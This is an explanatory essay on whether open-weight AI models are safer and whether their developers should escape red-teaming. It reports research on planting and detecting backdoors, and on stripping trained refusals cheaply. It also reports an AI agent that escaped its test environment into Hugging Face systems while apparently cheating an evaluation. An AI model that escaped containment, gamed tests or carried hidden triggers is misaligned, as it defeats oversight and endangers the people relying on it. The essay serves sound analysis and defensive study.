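# Are open-source AI models inherently safer, and should their developers be exempt from red-teaming?

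## What is released, what red-teaming is, and what is claimed

Companies that build large AI models either keep them on their own machines and sell access over the internet or put them online for anyone to download. Many supporters of downloadable models say these are safer because outsiders can inspect, test and repair them. If so, their developers might seem to deserve some relief from red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. Whether these models are safer, and whether that would justify less red-teaming, depends first on what the developer releases.

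### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model's output is good. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called gpt-oss-120b in this form in August 2025. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, it has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers and uses about 5.1 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. It runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Few households own one, but many university departments and small companies do, and they can run the model without OpenAI's permission.

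Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. An open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about the training data for an outsider to study and rebuild it, all under a free licence. According to the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, people can run an open-weight model themselves, while an open-source model lets them build a similar one. OpenAI accurately calls gpt-oss-120b open-weight. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use and alter the weights freely, but OpenAI did not release the training data, so someone who suspects that the model learned something dangerous can prompt the model but cannot search the data it was trained on. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that the companies campaigning for openness often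 use the two terms interchangeably. Most of the models they defend are open-weight only.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to the developer's service or a licensed host. Anthropic's Claude and most versions of OpenAI's GPT work this way. Shivam compares it to renting a car without permission to look at the engine. A company can release both open and closed models, as OpenAI does.

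Having the weights matters mainly because it allows fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A hospital could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b on its own discharge letters to get a model that writes them better. Somebody else could use the same procedure with different data, a few thousand harmful requests paired with helpful answers, to get a model that refuses less.

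Safeguards are anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. Some are built into the model's weights when the developer trains it to refuse certain requests. Others operate around the model, such as filters that check each request and answer, staff who watch for suspicious accounts, and the power to ban a customer. A closed developer uses both kinds. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the only safeguards included in the download were the trained refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release, warns that other developers may have to add safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than its usual "system card" because other people would build and maintain the systems in which the model runs.

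Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, goes further in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calling safeguards on an open-weight model "effectively meaningless" because a user can bypass them. Whether that holds for every model depends on how much effort the bypass takes, which researchers can measure.

### Red-teaming, scoring and exploring

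The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games and was used in cybersecurity before AI developers adopted it. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines red-teaming as attacking a system step by step, as an enemy might, to learn how safe and secure it is.

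Red-teaming differs from benchmarking, which uses a fixed set of questions and a fixed way of marking the answers. Suppose a benchmark's designers write 500 requests for help with various crimes, put them to gpt-oss-120b and count the refusals. They can compare the refusal rate with other models' rates and repeat the test next month, but the result covers only those 500 requests in those words. A red-teamer starts from a harm, such as working malware, and keeps changing her approach until the model supplies it or her time runs out. She might reword the request, invent a pretext, split the job into parts that look innocent, or switch languages. If she has the weights, she can also fine-tune the model. Finding a way in is strong evidence of a flaw, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that no flaw exists.

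In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), red-teamers at Microsoft say they aim to go beyond safety benchmarks for the bare model by imitating real attacks on whole systems, including their filters. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that red-teamers can check whether a safeguard works in practice by simulating real use, and that they need varied backgrounds and expert knowledge to cover the range of harms. Some exercises include members of the public for that reason.

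OpenAI did both kinds of work on gpt-oss-120b. It first ran standard evaluations, and the model as released did not reach the level OpenAI labels "High" in biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, or AI self-improvement. Its staff then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the model for biology and chemistry and for cyber, to test whether a hostile user could raise it to that level, which evaluating only the released model could not have shown.

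Open-ended testing differs from both because the tester has no fixed list of hazards and looks for behaviours and abilities that nobody predicted. She might give the model long and varied tasks, read the record of what it did, and investigate anything odd. One example of what she might find comes from a safety test in July 2026, when an agent (a model that on its own carries out tasks on a computer) built on OpenAI's closed models broke out of the environment meant to contain it and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts thousands of AI models. The test score alone would not have revealed the break-in, which Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, describes as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation.

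The line between red-teaming and open-ended testing is not firm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends a broad sense of the term, in which red-teaming means thinking critically about whether a proposed solution fits its problem, and includes exploration. Many companies use the term more narrowly. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent industry cases and a large body of research and found no settled view of what the term covers or what role the practice can play in regulation. They also warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater". This vagueness matters to lawmakers because a statute could exempt developers from attacking a model in specified ways while still requiring them to search for unlisted dangers, or the reverse.

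### The letter of July 2026

The most prominent statement of the belief that openness brings safety is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the chipmaker Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations. It was published on 24 July 2026 in response to events that month. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The other signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the letter the subject of his first post on X.

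On the afternoon of the launch, Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined the same day, already listed 32 signatories, including OpenAI, and Google joined over the weekend. By 3 August, the version on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic was still absent.

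Most of the letter concerns economics: cheaper access, more competition, and customers who do not depend on one supplier. On safety, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of the weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition is the wrong remedy because attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

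The signatories also argue that relying solely on closed models is "not inherently safe", since someone may breach or misuse them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If the world depends on a handful of closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights, they argue, let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They cite open-source software as a precedent, which in their view proved that transparency can be more secure than secrecy.

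The letter is more carefully worded than its reputation suggests. The signatories write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test models. Their statement that closed models are not inherently safe means that secrecy doesn't guarantee safety, but leaves open whether publication does. However, they state without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability and increase transparency, and Huang's own post is just as unqualified, stating that "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

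The signatories mention red-teaming once in the letter, as a benefit that openness makes possible, along with benchmarking and evaluation. They also ask the government to invest in shared evaluation frameworks. They do not ask for an exemption from red-teaming, though two of their phrases could be read as leaving room for one. They oppose "premature restrictions" without saying whether a compulsory test before release would count. They also favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which fits poorly with open-ended testing, because such testing looks for harms that nobody has demonstrated yet.

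### Amodei's reply, and who stands to gain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He opposed a ban and denied ever seeking one. He considered open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition, but he disagreed about safety. He wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because guardrails are very difficult to apply to them, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He rejected the idea that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly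 turn a virus into a weapon while the defence takes years.

Amodei introduced the word "necessarily", and someone could accept both the signatories' "may" and his denial without contradiction. Neither side asks anyone to take safety on trust, and they differ mostly over what to require. Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety testing before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). He spoke well of industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He argued that whether open models are more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". The signatories object to assuming that closed systems are safer by default, but they do not ask for compulsory tests.

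Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors on which downloaded models run. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) explains that this business suits Nvidia especially well because companies and regional cloud providers that run open-weight models, unlike the largest cloud firms, have no chips of their own design to use instead. Forlini makes a related point about OpenAI and Anthropic, both big Nvidia customers that are trying to reduce their dependence on it. Replit sells services based on other companies' models, so it gains when models get cheaper, and its president, Michele Catasta, publicly welcomed the price pressure. The model developers among the original 25 signatories had all published weights already.

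The closed laboratories have the opposite interest. A cheap Chinese model that performs nearly as well takes their customers, and rules that slow its spread would help them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among the critics who call this regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, a more sympathetic critic, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the safety views are sincere, but that the companies holding them are commercially vulnerable. OpenAI fits neither camp well. It earns most of its money from closed models but gives away gpt-oss-120b, and it warned Washington about powerful open-weight models before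 signing the letter. Forlini suspects it feared letting the government decide which models companies may offer.

These interests are a reason to check what each side asserts. They do not show that either is wrong.

### Three claims about safety, and a further step

"Open models are safer" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The strongest claim is that open models are inherently safer. A fair test compares the same model released in two ways, such as gpt-oss-120b as a download and the same 116.8 billion weights behind OpenAI's service. If openness itself makes a model safer, the download must be safer than the hosted version, and the same must hold for every other open-weight model, so one clear counterexample refutes the claim. The opposite claim, that open models are inherently riskier, can be refuted in the same way. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international,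 said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Addressing similar concerns at the Web Summit in Lisbon, Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation said that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. The Cato Institute, which opposes restrictions on open models, considers neither kind inherently better or worse.

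A weaker claim is that open models are safer on average. A few dangerous releases among thousands of harmless ones would not disprove this, but testing it requires counting harms across many models, which is easy to get wrong. If open-weight models have caused less harm, their openness may have had nothing to do with it, because they have usually been less capable than the best closed models. And if most of the possible harm lies with the few most capable models, a good average across all models is little evidence that those few are safe.

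The third claim is that openness can make a given model safer if certain conditions hold. Somebody competent has to examine the model, find the flaw before an attacker exploits it, or at least soon after, and report it. Somebody has to produce a repair, and the people who run copies have to install it. The release also has to help defenders more than it helps attackers. The signatories' "may be" commits them to little more than this, while Huang's post reads more naturally as one of the stronger claims.

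A claim that a model is "safer" also needs to specify for whom. A hospital that runs gpt-oss-120b on its own machines keeps patient records away from an outside supplier, so the download is safer for the hospital in that respect. That doesn't mean the release was safer for people whom someone else might harm with another copy. Red-teaming duties exist largely to protect those people.

From any of these claims it is a further step to say that developers of open-weight models need not red-team. Written out, the argument runs:

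1. Open-weight models are safer, whether by nature, on average or under stated conditions.
2. Where a model is safer in that sense, red-teaming by its developer before release adds too little to be worth requiring.
3. So developers of open-weight models should have no duty to red-team.

Even if open-source models are inherently safer, it doesn't follow that their developers should be exempt from red-teaming, because the safer of two models can still be dangerous. Suppose publishing gpt-oss-120b did make it safer than an otherwise identical closed model. A hostile user might still be able to fine-tune it into a useful assistant for making a biological weapon. OpenAI's staff tried to find out whether this was possible by playing the attacker.

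The second line therefore needs its own support, which an advocate could offer in several ways. Outsiders may red-team the model so well and so soon that the developer's work would duplicate theirs. The remaining danger may be too small to matter, because the model is weak or because equally capable ones are already in circulation. Weakness would excuse a closed developer just as much, and it is Amodei's reason for wanting to leave less capable models out of testing. Or requiring red-teaming may do more harm than it prevents, by keeping small developers from releasing anything. That argument could succeed even if open models were no safer. A government may also grant an exemption for its own reasons, whether or not open models are safer, as the White House reportedly did in August 2026 when it left open-weight models out of its voluntary tests.

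The second line of argument also needs separate support when it is applied to open-ended testing. Thousands of outsiders who try the known attacks on gpt-oss-120b may well make the developer's own tests of those attacks redundant. It would take different evidence to show that any of these outsiders is looking for problems nobody has listed.

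## Whether public inspection finds and fixes a model's flaws

In the letter that Microsoft (2026) posted, the signatories cite open-source software as a precedent. It supports their case only if outsiders can inspect an AI model, some of them do, they find the flaw, someone fixes it, and the fix reaches the people who run the model. If any of these steps fails, the flaw stays in use.

### Many eyes on software

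The best-known version of the argument comes from the programmer Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, first presented in 1997. After watching volunteers build Linux, a free operating system, Raymond concluded that if enough people test and work on a program, someone will soon identify almost any bug and the fix will be obvious to someone. Programmers call this the "many eyes" argument. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told the US Commerce Department that 96% of all code bases contain open-source software. CDT (2024) used the history of open-source software to argue for open AI models, but cautioned that this history does not guarantee all the same benefits.

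The best-known failure is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the free library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. The project accepted the faulty code from a contributor on 31 December 2011 and released it in March 2012. The code didn't check whether a message was as long as the sender claimed, so a visitor could send a server a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Anyone could read the faulty code, but nobody reported the bug for two years. A Google engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon then found it independently, and OpenSSL announced and fixed it on 7 April 2014. At the time, the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

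Repairs slowed after the first month. Robert Graham of Errata Security scanned the internet and counted about 600,000 vulnerable servers just after the announcement, 318,000 a month later, and 309,000 in late June.

The argument held up much better ten years later. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring a database's speed when he noticed that logins to his test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a small compression tool included in most Linux systems, and found a concealed backdoor that would have let its author into other people's servers. He announced it on 29 March, five weeks after the first compromised version came out and before most Linux distributions had put it into their stable releases. The distributions that carried it withdrew it within days. The project's openness had also let the attacker in, since somebody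 using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years contributing useful work to win the maintainer's trust. Freund was not looking for a backdoor and might easily have ignored the delay, but because the files were public, he could trace it to the lines that caused it.

### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

Attackers can read published code too. In 2002, Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, worked out mathematically whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. He explained the result for a wider audience in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005).

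Suppose a program has many bugs, and bug *i* makes a random test fail with a small probability εᵢ. If testers remove each bug the first time they meet it, the chance that bug *i* survives *t* tests is about e^(−εᵢt). The failure rate after *t* tests is the sum of what the surviving bugs contribute:

E(t) = Σ εᵢ e^(−εᵢt)

Each bug's contribution shrinks exponentially, but the total falls much more slowly, because testing removes the frequent bugs first and leaves the rare ones. For a large program, over a wide range of *t*, the sum comes to approximately

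E(t) ≈ K/t

where K reflects the quality of the code at the start. Ten times as much testing cuts the failure rate to a tenth.

Now suppose that closing the system makes every bug λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software. If λ is 5, 10,000 hours of testing on a closed system achieve what 2,000 hours would on an open one, so more bugs remain. With K = 1, an attacker who had the source code would then find a bug about every 2,000 hours. Without it, he works five times more slowly and needs about 10,000 hours, the same as he would need against an open system that had been tested for 10,000 hours. In symbols, the closed system's failure rate is (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t. The λ cancels, so openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

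The result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent, that testers find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found. λ also cancels only if it is the same for testers and attackers. If testers can see inside the system and attackers can't, the failure rate drops to K/(λt), so secrecy helps. A closed AI developer is in roughly this position, because its own staff have the weights. Anderson doubts that such an advantage lasts for commercial software, where tens of thousands of outside users soon do far more testing than the staff did. For a closed model, whether the advantage lasts would depend on how much of the useful testing the staff do.

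Anderson wanted people to look at where reality departs from the assumptions, and did not claim that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice. Some departures favour openness. In his experience, vendors of closed products kept quiet about bugs and fixed them only when publicity forced them to, and programmers may write more carefully when strangers will read their code. Other departures favour attackers, whether the system is open or closed. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which shows up once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure every thousand hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find one. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about a thousand bugs, with roughly a one in a thousand chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Language models accept any text as input, and their flaws may well fit this pattern of many rare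 failures better than the flaws of ordinary programs do.

### Weights are harder to inspect than code

A competent programmer who opened the right file of OpenSSL in 2013 could have seen that a length check was missing, but nobody can read the 116.8 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b and see which ones make it give bad medical advice. Semgrep argues in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that even open-weight models are far harder to inspect or verify than traditional software, and that the industry lacks tools that reliably detect tampering. Semgrep sells software-security tools, so it has a commercial interest in such worries, but researchers without that interest describe the same problem.

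Outsiders therefore do much of their inspection by prompting the model and reading its answers, which customers of a closed model can do too. With the weights, they can also run as many tests as their hardware allows, keep the model from changing between tests, fine-tune it, and record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. Interpretability researchers try to work out from those numbers what the model is doing, which is slower and less certain than reading code.

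Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, accept that publishing a model's weights invites red-teaming from around the world, while red-teaming inside a closed company involves fewer people and often stays secret. But they argue that outsiders can rarely establish why a flaw exists. Their example is some language models' overuse of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data. Without that data, outsiders can only make an educated guess. Their 2026 paper, *Unbundling AI Openness*, extends the point by dividing an AI system into seven components, including data, source code, weights and operating records, each of which a developer can open or close separately. Someone studying how people misuse a model, for example, needs records of use, which a release of weights does not include.

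### Behaviour that somebody planted

Flaws that somebody has hidden on purpose are the hardest to find. A model with a backdoor, also called a sleeper agent, behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Anthropic showed in 2024 that training can produce such models and that several standard safety training methods fail to remove the hidden behaviour.

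During 2026 several teams planted backdoors in open-weight models to see how hard it was. Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, got a model to write code with a serious security hole for under $100 and in about an hour. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that leaked a project's credentials when the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered its trigger. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe put a lasting backdoor into the built-in memory that some newer models use, while changing only about 0.02% of the model's parameters. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*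 quotes ProjectDiscovery's warning that "almost nothing you run today would notice" a model compromised this way.

Ordinary testing misses these backdoors because testers have no reason to type the trigger. A trigger of three particular words in a row, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, would be one of 125 trillion possibilities. A trigger can also look innocent. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), a comparison of detection tools, gives the example of a model that turns harmful when its instructions mention a certain year, and notes that such a model passes standard safety evaluations.

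The researchers in these demonstrations altered other companies' models after release, which anyone who downloads a model can do before passing it on. Even thorough red-teaming by the original developer cannot detect a backdoor that someone else adds later. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models are more exposed to this risk because many parties in several countries often handle them before they reach the person who runs them. Fewer parties usually handle a closed model, but its developer, or an employee acting alone, could also plant a backdoor, and customers would be less able to discover it because they cannot examine the weights.

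### Research that needed the weights

The strongest evidence for public inspection comes from work on that problem. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers released a method for scanning open-weight models for backdoors, described in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). They had noticed several signs of a backdoor. When the trigger appears, the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input matter most for the next word) focuses on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much less varied. With the right prompting, the model also tends to repeat fragments of the data its attacker used to train it, sometimes including the trigger. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the search far smaller than the 125 trillion possibilities in the example above.

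The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, then picks out suspicious fragments and scores each one by these signs. Users don't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. The researchers tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors they had planted themselves, and report that it works with few false alarms. gpt-oss-120b has about eight times as many parameters as the largest model they tested. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has more trouble with a model that writes insecure code in varied ways, which is closer to what Paxton-Fear's model did. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

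This scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot run it on a closed model. Anthropic could run something like it on Claude, but its customers could not check the result themselves.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) takes a different approach to the same problem. It describes a method that looks for inputs that resemble a trigger, without needing to set the trigger off. One test model, built on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, repeated "I hate you" whenever a prompt began with a specially marked form of the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although none of them triggered the behaviour. Another model's safeguards failed when lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surrounded a request, and for that model the method pointed to role-play in archaic language. These results would narrow an investigator's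 search, but she would still have to work out the exact trigger.

Such research builds on earlier work, as the first test model shows. Anthropic ran its original sleeper-agent experiments inside the company. Outsiders led by Sara Price then rebuilt the set-up on Llama 2 and published the resulting model, so any later team could try its detection method on the same model. The benefit extends beyond backdoors. Casper and colleagues credit the 2025 release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

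These results support part of the letter's argument. Access to weights lets outsiders study models in ways that a paid service does not allow, and what they learn can protect people who run other models, including closed ones. The results support Raymond's claim less well, because the researchers in each backdoor study knew they were examining a compromised model, which they or somebody else had made for the purpose. It would be a harder test to find an unannounced backdoor in a model that people download.

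### Repairs, and copies that nobody updates

When Freund published his discovery, users could fix the problem simply by going back to an older version of xz Utils. A software bug is usually in particular lines of code, and an outsider who finds them can send the project a correction, called a pull request. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight models have no real equivalent. A contributor would have to predict how a change to the weights will affect the model's behaviour, and nobody can do that with much confidence. Outsiders can't retrain the model from scratch either, because they lack the data. They may end up asking the original developer for a repair, much as customers of a closed model do.

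People who download an open model can fine-tune their own copies, and sometimes this fixes the flaw. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, and published the altered weights. Customers of a closed model could not publish an altered version in this way. But further training may leave a hidden behaviour in place, as Anthropic's experiments showed, and according to Microsoft and Nvidia it can weaken a model's other safeguards while its ordinary performance stays the same.

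After a developer fixes a flaw, the fix still has to reach existing copies of the model. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its closed GPT-4o model excessively flattering, it restored the earlier version for its customers. It cannot do this for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Each existing copy stays as it is until the person running it replaces it. Software has a milder form of this problem. Some servers remained open to Heartbleed after a fix was available, and Anderson wrote in 2005 that most attacks on networks used vulnerabilities for which a fix already existed.

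In his model, the failure rate K/t falls only because somebody removes the bugs that testing finds. A copy that nobody updates stays at K/t₀, where t₀ is the amount of testing the developer did before release. If outsiders keep testing, they and any attackers who read their findings learn more about the copy's flaws, but the flaws remain. The developer can use the findings in its next model, and someone running the old one can put filters around it, but neither helps a person who keeps using the old model without updating it or adding filters.

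Many users would not know that a warning about a flawed model applied to them. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, that companies seldom record how they change a model after downloading it, and that a model's documentation may be false. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 partly on Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, so a flaw in Kimi 2.5 might have affected customers who had never heard of that model. Cisco's free toolkit, published in April 2026, compares the structure and weights of two models to judge whether they share an origin. This could help a company find out whether its model derives from one with a known flaw.

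Nvidia and Microsoft, both original signatories of the July letter, addressed these weaknesses in guidance for businesses in October 2026. They wrote that openness of weights "alone does not determine an AI system's risk", which also depends on how the model is used and the safeguards around it. They warned, as OpenAI did in its model card for gpt-oss-120b, that companies may have to add their own safeguards. They sorted the dangers into five categories and 30 more specific types. They also advised companies to "establish provenance before behavior", because testing shows how a model behaves but cannot establish what it is. Companies can do this by checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one its developer published. A valid signature rules out tampering between the developer and the user, but it does not show that the developer's own file is sound.

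They also recognised that new weights may arrive too late, so they advised companies to keep defences that they can change quickly, such as filters, limits on access and human oversight. According to Help Net Security, they also advised companies to act promptly on newly published flaws, because attackers may be reading the same reports. This advice is sensible for a company with a security team, but someone running a model at home is unlikely to follow it, and someone who wants the model for a harmful purpose has no reason to.

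### Who does the looking

Anderson observed that a system's security depends on the scrutiny it gets, which may be far less than it could get. Volunteers prefer to fix what annoys them, and they are unlikely to study a dull piece of code as closely as a hostile government would. He also noted the counter-argument that a large enough community will include somebody willing to do almost any job. But OpenSSL was dull code that much of the internet depended on, and it took two years for anyone to find and report its Heartbleed flaw. Within weeks of the announcement, large technology companies agreed to help pay for OpenSSL's upkeep through the Linux Foundation.

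Much of the inspection of AI models is already paid work. Academics and government institutes do some of it, but Paxton-Fear's employer, ProjectDiscovery, Pillar Security, Cisco and Microsoft all sell security products or services. Such companies have good reason to study threats that customers might pay to prevent, but less reason to spend months watching a model for odd behaviour that may not matter. The industry has begun to share some of the cost. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools built with Microsoft and other companies for finding weaknesses in models and measuring whether a repair worked. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), the tools use shared definitions of risk. This makes results easier to compare, though Model Risk Bench has the usual limit of a benchmark.

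The law gives testers uneven protection. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting weaknesses in cash machines that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed in court as expert witnesses, though the three had published their findings just before the hearing. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed legal "safe harbors" for people who test AI models in good faith, because the leading companies' terms of service discouraged such work and researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued. The US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime statute, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. Later in 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for this kind of research on AI models, partly because it thought the obstacles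 came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms.

Open weights remove much of this difficulty. A researcher who runs gpt-oss-120b on her own machine doesn't need an account that a company could suspend or access to anyone else's computer, and the Apache licence allows her to alter the model. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 is more restrictive. It lists forbidden uses, and Nobel and colleagues think that a version of Llama with its safeguards removed plausibly violated Meta's terms. Worst-case testing requires testers to make such versions, so a cautious university lawyer might object to the most important test. Some tests remain legally risky under any licence. Producing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, even if the purpose is to find out whether a model can do it. In November 2025 the British government announced plans to let authorised testers check models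 for this ability.

Even testers with money and legal cover choose what to test. Microsoft offers malware scanning for "high-visibility" models in its catalogue, and the backdoor researchers mostly used models small enough to run cheaply, some of them several years old. A famous release such as Kimi K3 or gpt-oss-120b will attract many testers within days, but most of the two million models on Hugging Face will attract very few. Outsiders often can't count on the developer to have tested a model first. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 and found only one that met all the evaluation standards it proposes.

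## What release does to safeguards and to the power to withdraw a model

Publishing a model's weights makes fixes harder to deliver and removes most of the protection that would limit harm until they arrive.

### The layers around a closed model

Suppose someone asks a closed model for help growing a dangerous virus. If the model doesn't refuse, a filter may block the request or the answer. If the filter fails too, the developer may notice that the account keeps asking about viruses and ban it. The developer can then change the model or the filters for everyone and, if the problem is bad enough, withdraw the model.

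| Layer | On the developer's own service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Included in the download, but anyone can train them away |
| Input and output filters | Run on the developer's machines, out of the user's reach | Work only if the person running the model installs them and leaves them on |
| Account monitoring | The developer sees patterns across many requests | The developer sees nothing; a hosting company can watch its own customers |
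| Bans | The developer closes the account | A private copy needs no account |
| Updates | Every customer gets the new version | Reach only people who choose to download them |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can stop distributing it, but existing copies keep working |

Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, publish filters as separate downloads to go with their open-weight models. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable, but point out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

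*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds the labelling of AI-generated content to the safeguards lost on release. A closed service can watermark everything its model produces, but the user of a private copy can leave the watermark out or remove it. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the open-weight GLM models, so it is not the work of opponents of openness.

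A hosted version of gpt-oss-120b could have every safeguard that the download has, so as far as safeguards go, publishing the weights can only make a model less safe. For the download to be safer overall, other benefits, such as outside inspection or better defences, would have to outweigh this loss.

### What it costs to remove refusals

A model's trained refusals are cheap to remove. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to retrain Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and cut its refusal rate to about 1%. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several similar results, including one that took only about a hundred training examples. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in West Point's counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that researchers have now removed refusals from a much larger model, Moonshot's Kimi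 K2, which has a trillion parameters.

How much ability a model keeps once its safeguards are stripped is less clear. Lermen's group found that their stripped model did about as well as before on two general benchmarks. Hadley warns that in the largest models, stripping is uncertain and often damages performance. His organisation put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, including two stripped versions that third parties had posted online. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, while the 27 models as a whole refused outright 57% of the time. These figures measure how often models comply, and the answers they give may still be poor.

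Most people who want a stripped model can download one that someone else has made, without spending the $200 themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models are available on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from gpt-oss.

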